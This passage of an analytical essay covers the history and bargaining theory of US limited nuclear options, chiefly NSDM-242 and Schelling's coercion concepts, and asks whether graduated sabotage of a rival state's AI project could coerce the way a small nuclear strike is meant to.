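# Limited nuclear strikes as bargaining signals, and whether sabotage of a rival AI project could work the same way

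## Why planners wanted nuclear options short of all-out war

A limited nuclear option is a plan, prepared before any crisis, to strike selected targets with a few nuclear weapons in order to influence what the opponent decides next. The attacker keeps most of its arsenal back as a reserve force, and the small strike can influence the opponent because they have to consider what that force could still destroy. The United States made such options official policy in January 1974, when President Richard Nixon signed the directive NSDM-242. Since 2025, writers on artificial intelligence have discussed a similar scheme, in which a state that feels threatened by a rival's AI project sabotages it, mildly at first and more severely if the rival continues.

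### Assured destruction and the credibility problem

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, built nuclear policy around what he called assured destruction. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a review of strategic forces for the 1968 budget, defined it as a "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. McNamara (1967) gave some of the figures publicly in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each (the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). Four hundred of them could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Attacking the United States would therefore be suicide, and McNamara expected a government that knew this not to attack.

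The Soviet Union could do much the same in return. McNamara's memorandum to Johnson put American deaths from a Soviet attack on military and urban targets at 30 to 45 percent of the population in 1971. Even if the war began with an American pre-emptive strike, the estimate was 28 percent.

The threat of full retaliation was credible as a response to an attack on American cities, but less credible as a response to anything smaller. If Soviet tanks crossed into West Germany, or a few Soviet missiles hit American air bases but spared the cities, a president who responded with the whole arsenal would bring the same destruction on American cities over something less than national survival. If Soviet leaders judged that no president would do this, the threat would not deter these smaller attacks.

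Allies saw this early, since they depended on extended deterrence, a nuclear state's promise to use its arsenal on another country's behalf. Luebkemeier (2025) calls this a commitment rather than a guarantee, because a state has to put the defence of its own territory first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), French president Charles de Gaulle told John F. Kennedy in Paris that year that each superpower could now destroy the other, and that the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory directly threatened. Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were the same, and that American troops were stationed in Europe so that any attack there would automatically be an attack on the United States. When Kennedy asked how France, once it had the bomb, would convince the Germans that it would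 use it for them, de Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. He argued more generally that a threat to defend one's own homeland needs little explanation, but a threat to fight for another country's has to be made believable, and stating it more forcefully is not enough.

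Allied doubts grew as the Soviet arsenal drew level with the American one, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US think tank. In his annual report of March 1974, reprinted in part in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), US defence secretary James Schlesinger admitted that the US government itself found it hard to believe it would answer a limited attack on military targets with assured destruction. Opponents might therefore be tempted to test it. Schlesinger wanted choices other than "suicide or surrender", an idea he traced to Kennedy. The existing plan for general nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), had only five attack options, and the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the product of a 1973 policy review.

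Some strategists denied that there was a gap to fill. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present*, the "nuclear revolution" school holds that nobody can win a full-scale nuclear war once both sides can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and that deterrence, even on behalf of allies, is fairly robust. One reason, which Schelling offered, is that even a responsible government cannot guarantee its own moderation after a nuclear weapon has gone off, so an opponent who considers an all-out reply irrational still cannot rule it out. The two sides disagree about how certain a threat has to look. If a small chance of catastrophe deters an opponent, the old threat was adequate, but if opponents discount a threat that it would be mad to carry out, Schlesinger had found a real weakness.

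### What a limited option is for

Schlesinger asked for measured responses that bore some relation to the provocation and might end the fighting before general nuclear war broke out. Even after a war had begun, the safety of American cities would depend on the enemy's fear of the nuclear forces the United States held in reserve. NSDM-242, as quoted in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*, called for attacks that would hold "some vital enemy targets hostage to subsequent destruction" and give the enemy a chance to reconsider.

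In a hypothetical case, Soviet divisions are breaking through in Germany, and the United States fires three warheads, all at airfields behind the advance. Losing three airfields would not stop the army. The strike succeeds only if Soviet leaders halt the advance because they conclude that the United States has shown it will run nuclear risks over Germany, has thousands of weapons left, and will not use them if the advance stops now.

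Unlike a limited strike, a disarming attack aims to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons so that the opponent's wishes no longer matter. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling called this brute force and distinguished it from coercion, which works through the victim's choice. He wrote that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. A disarming attack therefore has to be large and sudden, and each missile that survives is a partial failure, while a limited strike is deliberately small and leaves the enemy able to shoot back.

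A limited strike meant as a signal can look to its target like the start of a much larger attack. Schelling observed that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the means used. A handful of warheads on missile silos could be either, and the government under attack has very little time to work out which.

### The vocabulary of coercion

Strategists use a small set of terms for this, not always consistently. Tami Davis Biddle wrote *Coercion Theory* (2020), a guide for military officers, partly because official American doctrine had muddled Schelling's categories.

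Deterrence means using a threat to stop someone from starting an action. The Western garrison in West Berlin did this during the Cold War. It stayed where it was, and everyone understood that it would fight if Soviet forces came in. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat or limited harm to make someone stop or undo an action already under way. In June 1945 President Harry Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, and the French withdrew.

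Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence. A government trying to deter can make its threat and wait, but one trying to compel has to act first and set a deadline. The deadline has to give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Complying is also humiliating because the target has to give in publicly, whereas a government that has been deterred can say it never meant to attack. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

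Limited nuclear options serve as a deterrent in peacetime, and Schlesinger defended them chiefly on that ground. Using one during a war is mostly compellence, since the enemy is already doing the thing that has to stop. A state that objects to a rival's AI project would probably also face the harder task of compellence, because the project would already be running by the time it caused alarm.

Coercion can work by punishment or by denial. Punishment threatens or inflicts harm that outweighs what an action would gain, as when a navy blockades a country and cuts off needed resources until the government gives in. Denial makes an action unlikely to succeed. For example, NATO armies train to stop a Russian invasion so that planners in Moscow will expect one to fail. A small nuclear strike on an invading army's bases would do a little of both.

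Counterforce means aiming at an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, and not at its cities. McNamara proposed it as the response to a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO in a 1962 speech, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011). He soon played the idea down after an uproar. The usual targets are missile silos, airports, submarine bases and command posts, according to *US Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Its Problems* from the German research institute SWP. The term covers attacks on such targets whatever their purpose, so a limited option and a disarming attack can both be counterforce.

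Resolve is how much harm and risk a state will accept to get its way. North Vietnam had far less military power than the United States but outlasted it by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept. Biddle considers this typical, arguing that resolve usually matters more than military strength in deciding a coercive contest.

Every threat also needs an assurance, the promise that harm will stop if the target complies. To adapt Schelling's example, someone told "move back a mile or I shoot" will move only if he believes no demand for a second mile will follow. Such promises are hard to prove in advance, and an enemy would need a great deal of trust to believe one from a state that has just begun using nuclear weapons.

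Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict. Escalation control means keeping a conflict at a chosen level of violence, which takes restraint and understanding on both sides. Kennedy told de Gaulle that some American battalions had their own nuclear weapons, so a local clash over Berlin might lead to their use. De Gaulle doubted that escalation could be controlled. He told Kennedy that if anyone took a first step in using nuclear weapons, the second step and the last would probably follow.

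### AI projects and the fear of a rival's success

A frontier AI project tries to build the most capable AI systems yet. It needs specialised chips and data centres, the large buildings that house, power and cool them. Its researchers design training runs and look for better methods. In a training run, the chips work for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until it performs well. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The final weights are the finished product, so a thief who copies them has most of what the project paid for. Strategists worry about superintelligence as a goal of these projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as AI "vastly better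 than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and give a rival state two reasons to fear it. The owner might keep control of the system and use it to invent weapons that upset the nuclear balance, such as a means of finding submarines at sea or a missile defence good enough to block retaliation. Or the owner might lose control of it, which would endanger every country, including the owner's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives much the same two motives for sabotage.

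### Two questions and the evidence for them

Hendrycks and his colleagues expect such fears to lead states to threaten sabotage against each other's bids for dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion applies here too. A state that wrecks data centres until the project cannot continue is using brute force, because it needs nothing from the other government. Spoiling one training run, leaving the rest alone and waiting for the rival to call a halt is attempted coercion, and has the same structure as a limited nuclear option.

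Can a small nuclear attack, with far larger forces held in reserve, make a nuclear-armed rival yield, and could sabotaging a rival's AI project do the same? No state has ever carried out a limited nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed rival. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none. The evidence is therefore all indirect: declassified planning documents, formal theories of bargaining, technical studies of casualties and command systems, war games and opinion surveys, conventional strikes that governments intended as signals, and the record of covert sabotage and cyber operations.

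## What the declassified record shows about NSDM-242

### The war plan Nixon inherited

On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, Nixon heard a briefing on the SIOP at the Pentagon. It startled him and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, partly because they could not see how anyone would use the plan's attack options in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia. Historian William Burr's *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (2005) recounts this using declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The title comes from Kissinger's remark in August 1973 that having no other option was "the height of immorality".

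The planners had sorted Soviet and Chinese targets into three tasks. ALPHA covered long-range nuclear forces outside cities, along with the highest political and military command centres. BRAVO covered other military targets outside cities, such as barracks and tactical airfields. CHARLIE covered nuclear forces inside cities and 70 percent of urban industry. The five attack options combined these tasks in different ways. Burr gives the approximate size of each option in 1971.

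| Attack option | Tasks | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The 1973 policy review's lower figure of 2,500 warheads for the smallest option probably describes a later revision of the plan. A president could also order "withholds", which would spare the command centres in Moscow and Beijing so that there was still someone to talk to, or leave out a whole country, such as Poland or Romania. Withholds could reduce an attack of thousands of weapons, but not to as few as ten.

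Small nuclear strikes were physically possible. Commanders overseas had contingency plans for limited use, and the working group behind the 1973 review, whose report the State Department has published, thought the existing planning system could produce more. But the planners had no national policy on what such strikes were for.

In 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" across the top of the covering memo. In March 1970 he flew to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, for more briefings. Its commander reported afterwards that his staff had deliberately avoided discussing certain aspects of the plan. By July Kissinger was calling the SIOP the "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study of it.

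### The studies behind the directive

The Air Force and the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank, had meanwhile been studying "selective nuclear operations" under the name NU-OPTS. General Richard Yudkin described the work in a speech at Los Alamos in September 1969. He said small strikes would make American commitments more believable where national survival was not directly at stake. He granted that once some nuclear weapons had gone off, Washington and Moscow would both feel pressure to launch everything, but he expected both to feel stronger pressure not to.

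A committee that Kissinger chaired had already argued over something similar in May. Kissinger suggested that Soviet leaders might choose a small nuclear attack, because a decision to kill 180 million people would not be rational. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, called a limited attack the "least likely contingency" and said one could not believe that Moscow would fire just a few missiles at the United States. Officials kept disagreeing for years over whether to reason, as Kissinger did, from what a sensible government would want to do or, like Smith, from what they thought the Soviet government would do.

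Early in 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, to lead a panel on whether the war plans could adapt to a crisis. The panel's report was still secret when Burr wrote, but Philip Odeen of Kissinger's staff had summarised it. The panel proposed major, selective and limited options. Odeen thought the limited options might end a war early, "at a low level of destruction".

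While Foster's panel was working, Kissinger warned colleagues that the lack of smaller plans might leave the government "paralyzed in a crisis". Schlesinger, who then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the obstacle was technical, since limited strikes would need missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened targets such as silos. In January 1973 Odeen pointed out that the panel had given little detail about the limited and regional options, but he still urged quick action because nuclear policy had for too long been "out of the President's control".

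Kissinger ordered a wider review, NSSM 169, in February 1973. Foster again chaired it, and the State Department and CIA took part. The working group reported in June. The existing plan tried to protect Americans by destroying Soviet nuclear weapons before the Soviets could fire them, but the group had little confidence that this would keep the damage low. It proposed trying to influence Soviet leaders' decisions instead.

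The group assumed that every government has limits to what it wants and to the losses it will accept to get it. American strikes would show restraint while persuading the opponent that continuing would exceed those limits. But the group recognized that an enemy willing to suffer any loss, or unable to pause and reconsider, might not respond this way, so the large attack options would stay ready.

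Four requirements followed. American forces would strike enemy units in the area of the fighting, to deny them a local objective. They would keep the strikes within clear boundaries, far below the scale of a massive attack. They would hold in reserve a massive attack on what enemy leaders valued most. And they would leave the enemy's national command, communication and surveillance systems alone, so that enemy leaders could see what kind of attack it was, restrain their own forces and negotiate. The last requirement reversed the old plan, since ALPHA had put the highest command centres on the first list of targets.

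The group also raised but did not settle the question of how large a strike should be. A strike in a regional war had to be small enough to show that American aims were limited, yet strong enough to check the enemy while diplomats worked. If it went further, the enemy might fight on simply to improve his bargaining position. The group judged the risks higher when an attack was large, hit a superpower's own territory or hit strategic forces. By that standard, three warheads on Soviet troops in Iran would be safer than three on missile silos in Russia, although Soviet leaders would also have less to fear from them.

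A Pentagon team tested the scheme by writing five case studies, including some in which the United States used nuclear weapons first. The team concluded from them that nuclear weapons could be the most appropriate force in some situations. But it offered "no guarantee" that anyone could control escalation, and it admitted that nobody was "highly confident" of understanding what would deter Moscow or Beijing.

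### What Nixon signed and what Schlesinger told the public

Kissinger sent Nixon the draft directive in January 1974 with a memo, *Nuclear Policy*, in which he wrote that the idea of winning a nearly unlimited nuclear exchange had become "increasingly irrational". He asked for permission to sign the directive himself. Nixon approved the directive but circled the words "me to sign" and wrote "RN will sign", and he signed NSDM-242 on 17 January. Burr doubts that Nixon, who was by then fighting to stay in office, took much interest in what came next.

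NSDM-242 made it policy to end a war early, on terms acceptable to the United States and its allies, and at the lowest feasible level of conflict. To do this, Nixon ordered a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options" for use alongside diplomacy and conventional forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) quotes the passage on signalling, which called for limits on the "level, scope, and duration of violence" that the United States could clearly and credibly communicate to the enemy. According to Burr, the options were supposed to demonstrate both the seriousness of the situation and a "desire to exercise restraint".

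These two messages conflict, because a larger strike looks more serious but less restrained. The reserve force was supposed to reconcile them by supplying the threat while the small strike showed restraint. For this to work, the withheld weapons had to survive a long conflict and still fire on command, a property the planners called trans-attack stability. Otherwise the president might feel pressed to use them before he lost them. The working group also wanted a separate reserve, which it called a swing force, that could reinforce a limited attack and would protect the country from nuclear blackmail after a major war.

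An enemy can more easily read a limited strike as a signal if he already knows that such strikes are meant as signals. For this reason, the working group wanted some public explanation of the policy. It hoped foreign leaders would think in advance about controlling escalation and not respond automatically. Under Kissinger's memo, however, the directive would stay secret, and departments would describe it as an "evolution and refinement" of existing policy.

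Schlesinger, now defence secretary, made much of it public anyway. Before Nixon signed, Schlesinger told reporters about some features of the new targeting policy and stressed counterforce more than Kissinger would have. Commentators called it the "Schlesinger Doctrine", which Burr supposes dismayed Kissinger. In his annual report of March 1974, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schlesinger argued that Soviet missiles could now attack selected targets other than cities and that the United States needed a comparable ability. If deterrence failed, he wanted strikes accurate enough to destroy only the intended target, which drew him into a dispute over casualty estimates that year. He used the term "intrawar deterrence" for holding forces in reserve to protect American cities.

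He also wrote that the options "do not invite nuclear war; they discourage it", and that the change implied no major new weapon systems. The working group had been less sure about weapons, warning that advocates inside the Pentagon could use the new policy to lobby for programmes of marginal value and that Moscow might respond with programmes of its own.

### The guidance of April 1974

On 3 April Schlesinger issued instructions to the Joint Chiefs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) divided attack plans into four classes. Major attack options were massive attacks on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Selected attack options were parts of the major ones, each aimed at one kind of military threat. Limited nuclear options were generally smaller still and hit fixed targets. Regional nuclear options used weapons already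 in a theatre of war against the troops attacking there.

Schlesinger gave limited options three purposes. The first was to show Moscow or Beijing that a local conflict involved vital American interests. The second was to gain or increase military superiority in that conflict and inhibit further enemy operations. The third was to answer a limited nuclear attack. Only the first is purely a signal. The second is denial, and a general planning for it would choose targets to stop the enemy's army, which may take more weapons than sending a signal would.

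A "selected" option could still be enormous. The first was meant to neutralise the whole Soviet nuclear threat to the United States, including missile sites, submarine ports, bomber bases and warhead stores, though it excluded urban targets. Its target list also included the sensors and communications that would let Soviet leaders launch in time. The rules for escalation control called for sparing those systems, but they would be hit unless the president remembered to exempt them.

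Schlesinger's instructions for the limited options were much vaguer, and Burr suspects that plausible options were hard to devise. The new guidance shaped SIOP-5, the plan that took effect in early 1976. Under the new criteria, the population as such was no longer a target, but Defence Department analysts found that the change reduced expected Soviet deaths in a general war by only about two percent, because the political, economic and military targets were in populated areas.

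### Doubts inside the government

General John Meyer, the head of Strategic Air Command, would have had to carry out many of these strikes. In April 1973 he told a visitor from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that he doubted the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles "as limited", particularly in a crisis. If he was right, most of the strikes that the planners called limited would have failed as signals.

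Kissinger heard the objection in another form that August, when he chaired a meeting on the working group's report. He described a "nightmare" in which growing Soviet power and American troubles at home tempted someone to "take a run at us". He wanted military planners to begin at once, as though Nixon had already signed. He believed Soviet leaders "will be looking for excuses not to escalate". CIA director William Colby replied that they might escalate anyway "by misunderstanding or by a misguessing of indications".

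Kissinger was talking about what Soviet leaders would want. They could want an excuse to stop and still not know whether the first four warheads were the whole attack, which was Colby's concern. The planners had a partial answer to Colby, since they meant to spare Soviet sensors and command posts and could send messages over the hotline. But Soviet leaders would have to believe those messages while the country sending them was attacking with nuclear weapons.

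The third objection came from Kissinger's own staff at the State Department, which he now also headed. On 3 December 1973, Winston Lord, the director of its planning staff, approved a paper that accepted that flexibility had merits. But the paper raised concerns that the idea of controlled nuclear escalation might weaken deterrence, and that it would encourage overreliance on nuclear forces and overconfidence about where escalation would work. Kissinger wrote on it, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it." Nixon signed the directive six weeks later.

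Burr finds that Kissinger dismissed the doubts, and the papers support that finding. Kissinger had a serious case for wanting options other than the SIOP, and Lord's staff did not dispute that. But in Burr's account, Kissinger answered the specific worry about misreading with an unsupported expectation about Soviet motives.

### Why real options were hard to write

When officers began drafting limited options, Kissinger found many of them "too timid". The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* quotes a 1974 memo in which he argued that a strike needed a decisive military effect to make the enemy stop, and that a mild one would probably persuade the enemy "to persevere, or respond tit for tat, or both". Meyer thought an attack of more than a few missiles would not look limited. If he was right, and Kissinger was also right that a very small strike would not look serious,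 then no strike of any size would serve the purpose of NSDM-242.

A war game from the same year illustrates the difficulty. *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (National Security Archive, 2015) describes how the American team responded to a Soviet invasion of Iran. The game's White House authorised 85 nuclear weapons, and the team used 54 of them. A summary also held by the Archive lists the 85 as 47 for aircraft, 30 for artillery and 8 demolition charges, all for use against Soviet ground forces and their supply lines inside Iran. The Americans told Moscow at the moment of launch that the strike showed their resolve to preserve Iran. They expected the Soviets to be surprised by the first use of nuclear weapons and unsure whether Washington would go further.

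The players on the Soviet side understood the message. Their response was "reasoned and deliberate", and they sought political gain with conventional forces. But another passage held by the National Security Archive, apparently from the same game, describes a Soviet team that saw no face-saving way out and whose resolve hardened. That team fired nuclear weapons at five American aircraft carrier groups and at bases on Guam. It chose strikes that were large but "non-strategic", so that Washington would have to decide whether to start a bigger war. The Soviet players were only guessing at how Moscow would behave, so the game is weak evidence about real Soviet leaders. But it does show that a limited strike can fail even without Colby's misunderstanding, because an opponent can read the signal correctly and answer with a limited nuclear strike of its own.

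Three years after Nixon signed NSDM-242, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, told Carter that the policy had yielded "several problems and no solutions" (Brzezinski 1977, *Our Nuclear War Doctrine*). He thought a limited option was easy to design technically, but that choosing its purpose was hard. Progress on that had "apparently been nil", although the Joint Chiefs had approved a few options. He also asked where the president would be while running a limited nuclear war. Pentagon analysts had already warned that American command centres could not support one.

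Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, answered in August, and Brzezinski passed on the reply with his own comments in *Secretary Brown’s Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. The Pentagon's report explained why the drafting had stalled. Officers wrote options for militarily useful strikes because they knew how to judge military usefulness. They had no comparable way to judge how a strike would affect an opponent's decisions, which depended on facts that might not become clear until a crisis was under way. The options therefore mostly served to defend some area, although the policy's main purpose was to make a government change its mind.

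Brzezinski added that exercises Nixon had called for in NSDM-242 "never took place", and said the United States had a doctrine but only part of the capability to implement it. Brown and the Joint Chiefs nevertheless recommended keeping NSDM-242 for the time being. One of Brown's reasons was that incorporating a new policy into the war plan would take two years or more.

### What Washington knew of Soviet thinking

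In NSDM-242, Nixon also ordered the CIA to assess how Moscow and Beijing would react. The intelligence officer Fritz Ermarth directed the assessment, which came in August 1974, more than six months after Nixon signed the memorandum. Ermarth expected the Soviet military to keep its emphasis on "massive strikes" in both regional and intercontinental wars. He also expected its capability for limited nuclear operations in Europe or against China to grow over time, whatever Soviet officers thought of the idea. He judged the Soviets "less likely" to adopt limited use between continents. Burr reads this as a warning against Kissinger's belief that Moscow would look for excuses not to escalate.

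The assessment leaves some room for limited strikes in a regional war, but much less for strikes on Soviet territory. Even in a regional war, their prospects looked poor on the working group's evidence. In 1973 the group described Soviet doctrine as calling for nuclear attacks across the whole European theatre if Moscow believed NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. An American president preparing to fire three warheads could therefore trigger the larger attack before firing any.

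Brzezinski raised another mismatch in 1977, when he told Carter of a stated Soviet preference for attacking command and control at the start of a conflict. The American plan required that leaders on both sides could still receive messages and give orders. If the Americans spared the command posts in Moscow while Soviet missiles destroyed those in Washington, the United States might have nobody able to accept a Soviet offer to stop.

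All of this is American analysis of Soviet statements and forces, and Burr takes Ermarth's report as a sign of how uncertain the analysts were. Military doctrine describes what officers train to do, but political leaders may decide otherwise, so Kissinger's guess about Soviet leaders' motives could have been right even if Soviet doctrine contradicted it. Ermarth thought China's leaders would favour restraint because an unlimited exchange would be catastrophic for them, but he had no evidence that they were interested in selective strikes.

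### Later policy

Carter replaced NSDM-242 with a new directive, PD-59, in 1980. William Odom and Jasper Welch of Brzezinski's staff sent him the final text that May, and they reported in *Nuclear Employment PD* (1980) that Brown fully supported it. Officials soon disputed whether it was new. A memo in the National Security Archive's collection rejects the charge that PD-59 was "just a rehash" of Nixon's policy. According to the memo, NSDM-242 had put most weight on the cities and industry an enemy would need to recover after a war. PD-59 kept those targets in the SIOP but shifted the emphasis to military forces, command systems and war industry. Another White House memo, also from the National Security Archive, describes PD-59 as a significant step that put new emphasis on flexibility while keeping strong continuity with past deterrence doctrine.

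Ronald Reagan's administration went further in NSDD-13, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, which declared that if deterrence failed the United States and its allies "must prevail" and called for forces that could fight a nuclear war of indefinite duration. The directive kept part of the older logic. Planners were to design attacks on the Soviet leadership and economy that a president could withhold for a long time, which would give Moscow a strong incentive to stop before an all-out attack on American cities. But Nixon had wanted to end a war on "acceptable" terms, and Reagan wanted terms "favorable to the United States". The SIOP had also used the word "favorable" in the early 1960s.

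Payne and Costlow (2023), in *Back to the Future*, argue that every later administration, Republican and Democratic, accepted the direction that NSSM 169 and NSDM-242 had set. Their claim is fair for flexible options and forces held in reserve, but less convincing for the hope of stopping a war with a few warheads. Reagan's directive devotes far less space to that hope than to the ability to fight a long war.

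That hope became prominent again over Russia. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration ordered the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and the Pentagon announced in February 2020 that the Navy had deployed it. The administration feared that Russian planners expected to win a regional war by firing a few small nuclear weapons and leaving NATO with no reply of similar size. Specialists disagree about whether Russia has such a plan. Russia's published 2020 deterrence policy refers to preventing escalation and ending a conflict on terms acceptable to Russia. Some analysts read this as a hint of limited nuclear use, and others as a general statement about deterrence.

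Critics of the W76-2 raised a version of Meyer's doubt. The submarines that carry it also carry much more powerful warheads on the same type of missile, so a Russian radar operator watching one launch could not tell which kind was coming. Elbridge Colby's *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* argues for keeping limited nuclear strike options. Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, is the grandson of the CIA director who had warned Kissinger about misunderstanding.

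No president has ever ordered one of these strikes, so the documents record intentions, plans and doubts, but no results. The Pentagon's 1977 report called the question of how far limited strikes could influence Soviet actions during a nuclear war "perhaps unanswerable". It defended the options anyway, arguing that so much was at stake that even an approach with a low chance of success was worth pursuing when nobody had a clearly better one. That argument depends on the options doing no harm in the meantime. Lord's staff had doubted this in 1973, warning that a government with such plans might grow too confident that it could use them.

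## Theory: how a small strike is supposed to change an opponent's mind

The officers who drafted limited options in the 1970s could estimate how many airfields a plan would destroy, but not whether Moscow would then give in. Civilian theorists had worked on that problem since the 1950s and come up with four explanations of how a small strike could stop a powerful opponent. The victim might expect more harm if it kept fighting. Both sides might face a growing risk of a general war that neither wanted. The victim might learn that the attacker cared more about the dispute than the victim had thought. Or the attacker might have the advantage at every higher level of violence, so that fighting on could only make things worse for the victim. American planners drew on these ideas without separating them, although a strike designed to work in one of these ways may be poorly suited to another.

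### The expectation of more harm

In the earlier example of three American warheads fired at airfields behind a Soviet advance in Germany, the strike can coerce Soviet leaders only by making them think they could lose more. Nothing they do will bring the airfields back, so that loss alone gives them no reason to stop. It may give them a reason to hit back, since revenge, as Schelling observed, is one of the few satisfactions people get in war.

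Schelling argued that violence can change an opponent's mind only if the opponent anticipates it and can avoid it by giving way. He pointed out that a threat to kill a hundred million people is useless for stopping an attack if the threatened country expects to suffer those deaths whether or not it attacks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let V be what Soviet leaders would gain by continuing the advance, including the embarrassment they would avoid. Let H be the further harm the United States might do, q the probability of that harm if they continue, and s its probability if they stop. Stopping is the better choice when (q − s) × H is greater than V. Suppose H is five times V. If q is 0.6 and s is 0.1, (q − s) × H is 2.5 times V, and they should stop. If they suspect that the Americans will keep bombing whatever they do, s might be 0.5. The result is then half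 of V, and they should continue, even though H and q have not changed. A terrifying first strike can fail this way because it can raise both q and s.

H also depends on who is calculating it. Schelling noted that the German bombing of London in 1940 made Londoners suffer, but Churchill saw it mainly as a source of inefficiency that disrupted transport and made people late for work. A few casualties were not going to change his decisions. Soviet leaders could likewise regard the loss of three airfields as a military setback to work around. The attacker therefore has to know what the opponent's leaders value.

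This explanation also does not favour the side that strikes first. Schelling observed that opposing strengths can cancel out but that pain does not, so one side's power to hurt does not remove the other's. After losing three airfields, Moscow could destroy three in Britain and put the same choice to Washington.

### A risk that neither side controls

An American president could not easily convince Moscow that he would deliberately start a war that destroyed both countries over West Germany, but he could more easily convince it that he would make such a war a little more likely. Once three warheads have gone off, both sides put more forces on alert, officers in the field may get more authority to fire, and radar crews have less time to interpret an ambiguous track. The chance of general war has risen for both countries without either government choosing to fight one, and either can reduce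 that chance by backing down. Schelling (1980) called this the threat that leaves something to chance in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Strategists also call it brinkmanship.

In *The strategy of limited retaliation* (1990), a chapter of his book on nuclear deterrence theory, the political scientist Robert Powell distinguishes brinkmanship from limited retaliation, which coerces by harm. In both strategies, a state chooses from a range of limited options. These options differ in how likely they are to make the two sides lose control of events in brinkmanship, and in how much punishment they inflict in limited retaliation. If the leverage comes from risk, what the warheads hit matters much less, and a single explosion over an empty stretch of sea might work as well as three on airfields.

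The side that will tolerate more risk should win such a contest. Suppose a government gets nothing if it concedes, gains V if it wins the dispute, and loses W in a general war. It should accept a risk r of war only while r is less than V / (V + W). If war would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, the government should back down once the risk passes 1 percent. A rival that values winning about twice as much, so that war is only 49 times as bad, can accept up to 2 percent. The rival could then make the first government back down by raising the risk to 1.5 percent, provided both knew what the risk was.

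Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later co-founded the Hudson Institute, wrote that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong" (quoted in the institute's collection of extracts from his work). Part of the uncertainty is about the people involved. McDermott, writing on the psychology of brinkmanship, traces the role of chance to differences between leaders in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. One leader can never be sure what the other is thinking or feeling. If McDermott is right, the danger depends on who is in office, and nobody could calculate it from a count of missiles.

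Small risks also accumulate. Suppose, as an illustration, that each exchange of limited strikes carries an independent 5 percent chance of general war. The chance of general war is then about 14 percent over three exchanges and about 40 percent over ten (1 − 0.95^10). Neither government ever has to decide to accept a 40 percent risk, because at each step it considers only the next 5 percent.

The actual risk could be lower or higher than this. Frightened leaders might become more careful after each exchange, which would reduce the risk. Kahn, however, thought uncontrolled escalation more likely at the second, third or later use of nuclear weapons than at the first. If the chance began at 1 percent and doubled with each exchange, the cumulative chance would reach 28 percent after five exchanges.

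A government that uses harm as leverage needs tight control over its forces, so that it can stop when the victim complies. Brinkmanship uses risk as leverage, so it requires the government to be at least partly unable to guarantee that control. The working group behind NSDM-242 wanted to spare Soviet command posts and keep strikes within clear boundaries, which makes sense for controlling harm. But the better those measures worked, the less reason Soviet leaders would have to fear that events would get out of control.

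### What a strike reveals about resolve

A government knows roughly how much it would risk for West Germany, but its opponent has to guess. Announcing that it cares a great deal won't convince the opponent, because a government that cared very little would say the same thing. A government that does care needs a costly signal, an act that a less resolved state would be less willing to take.

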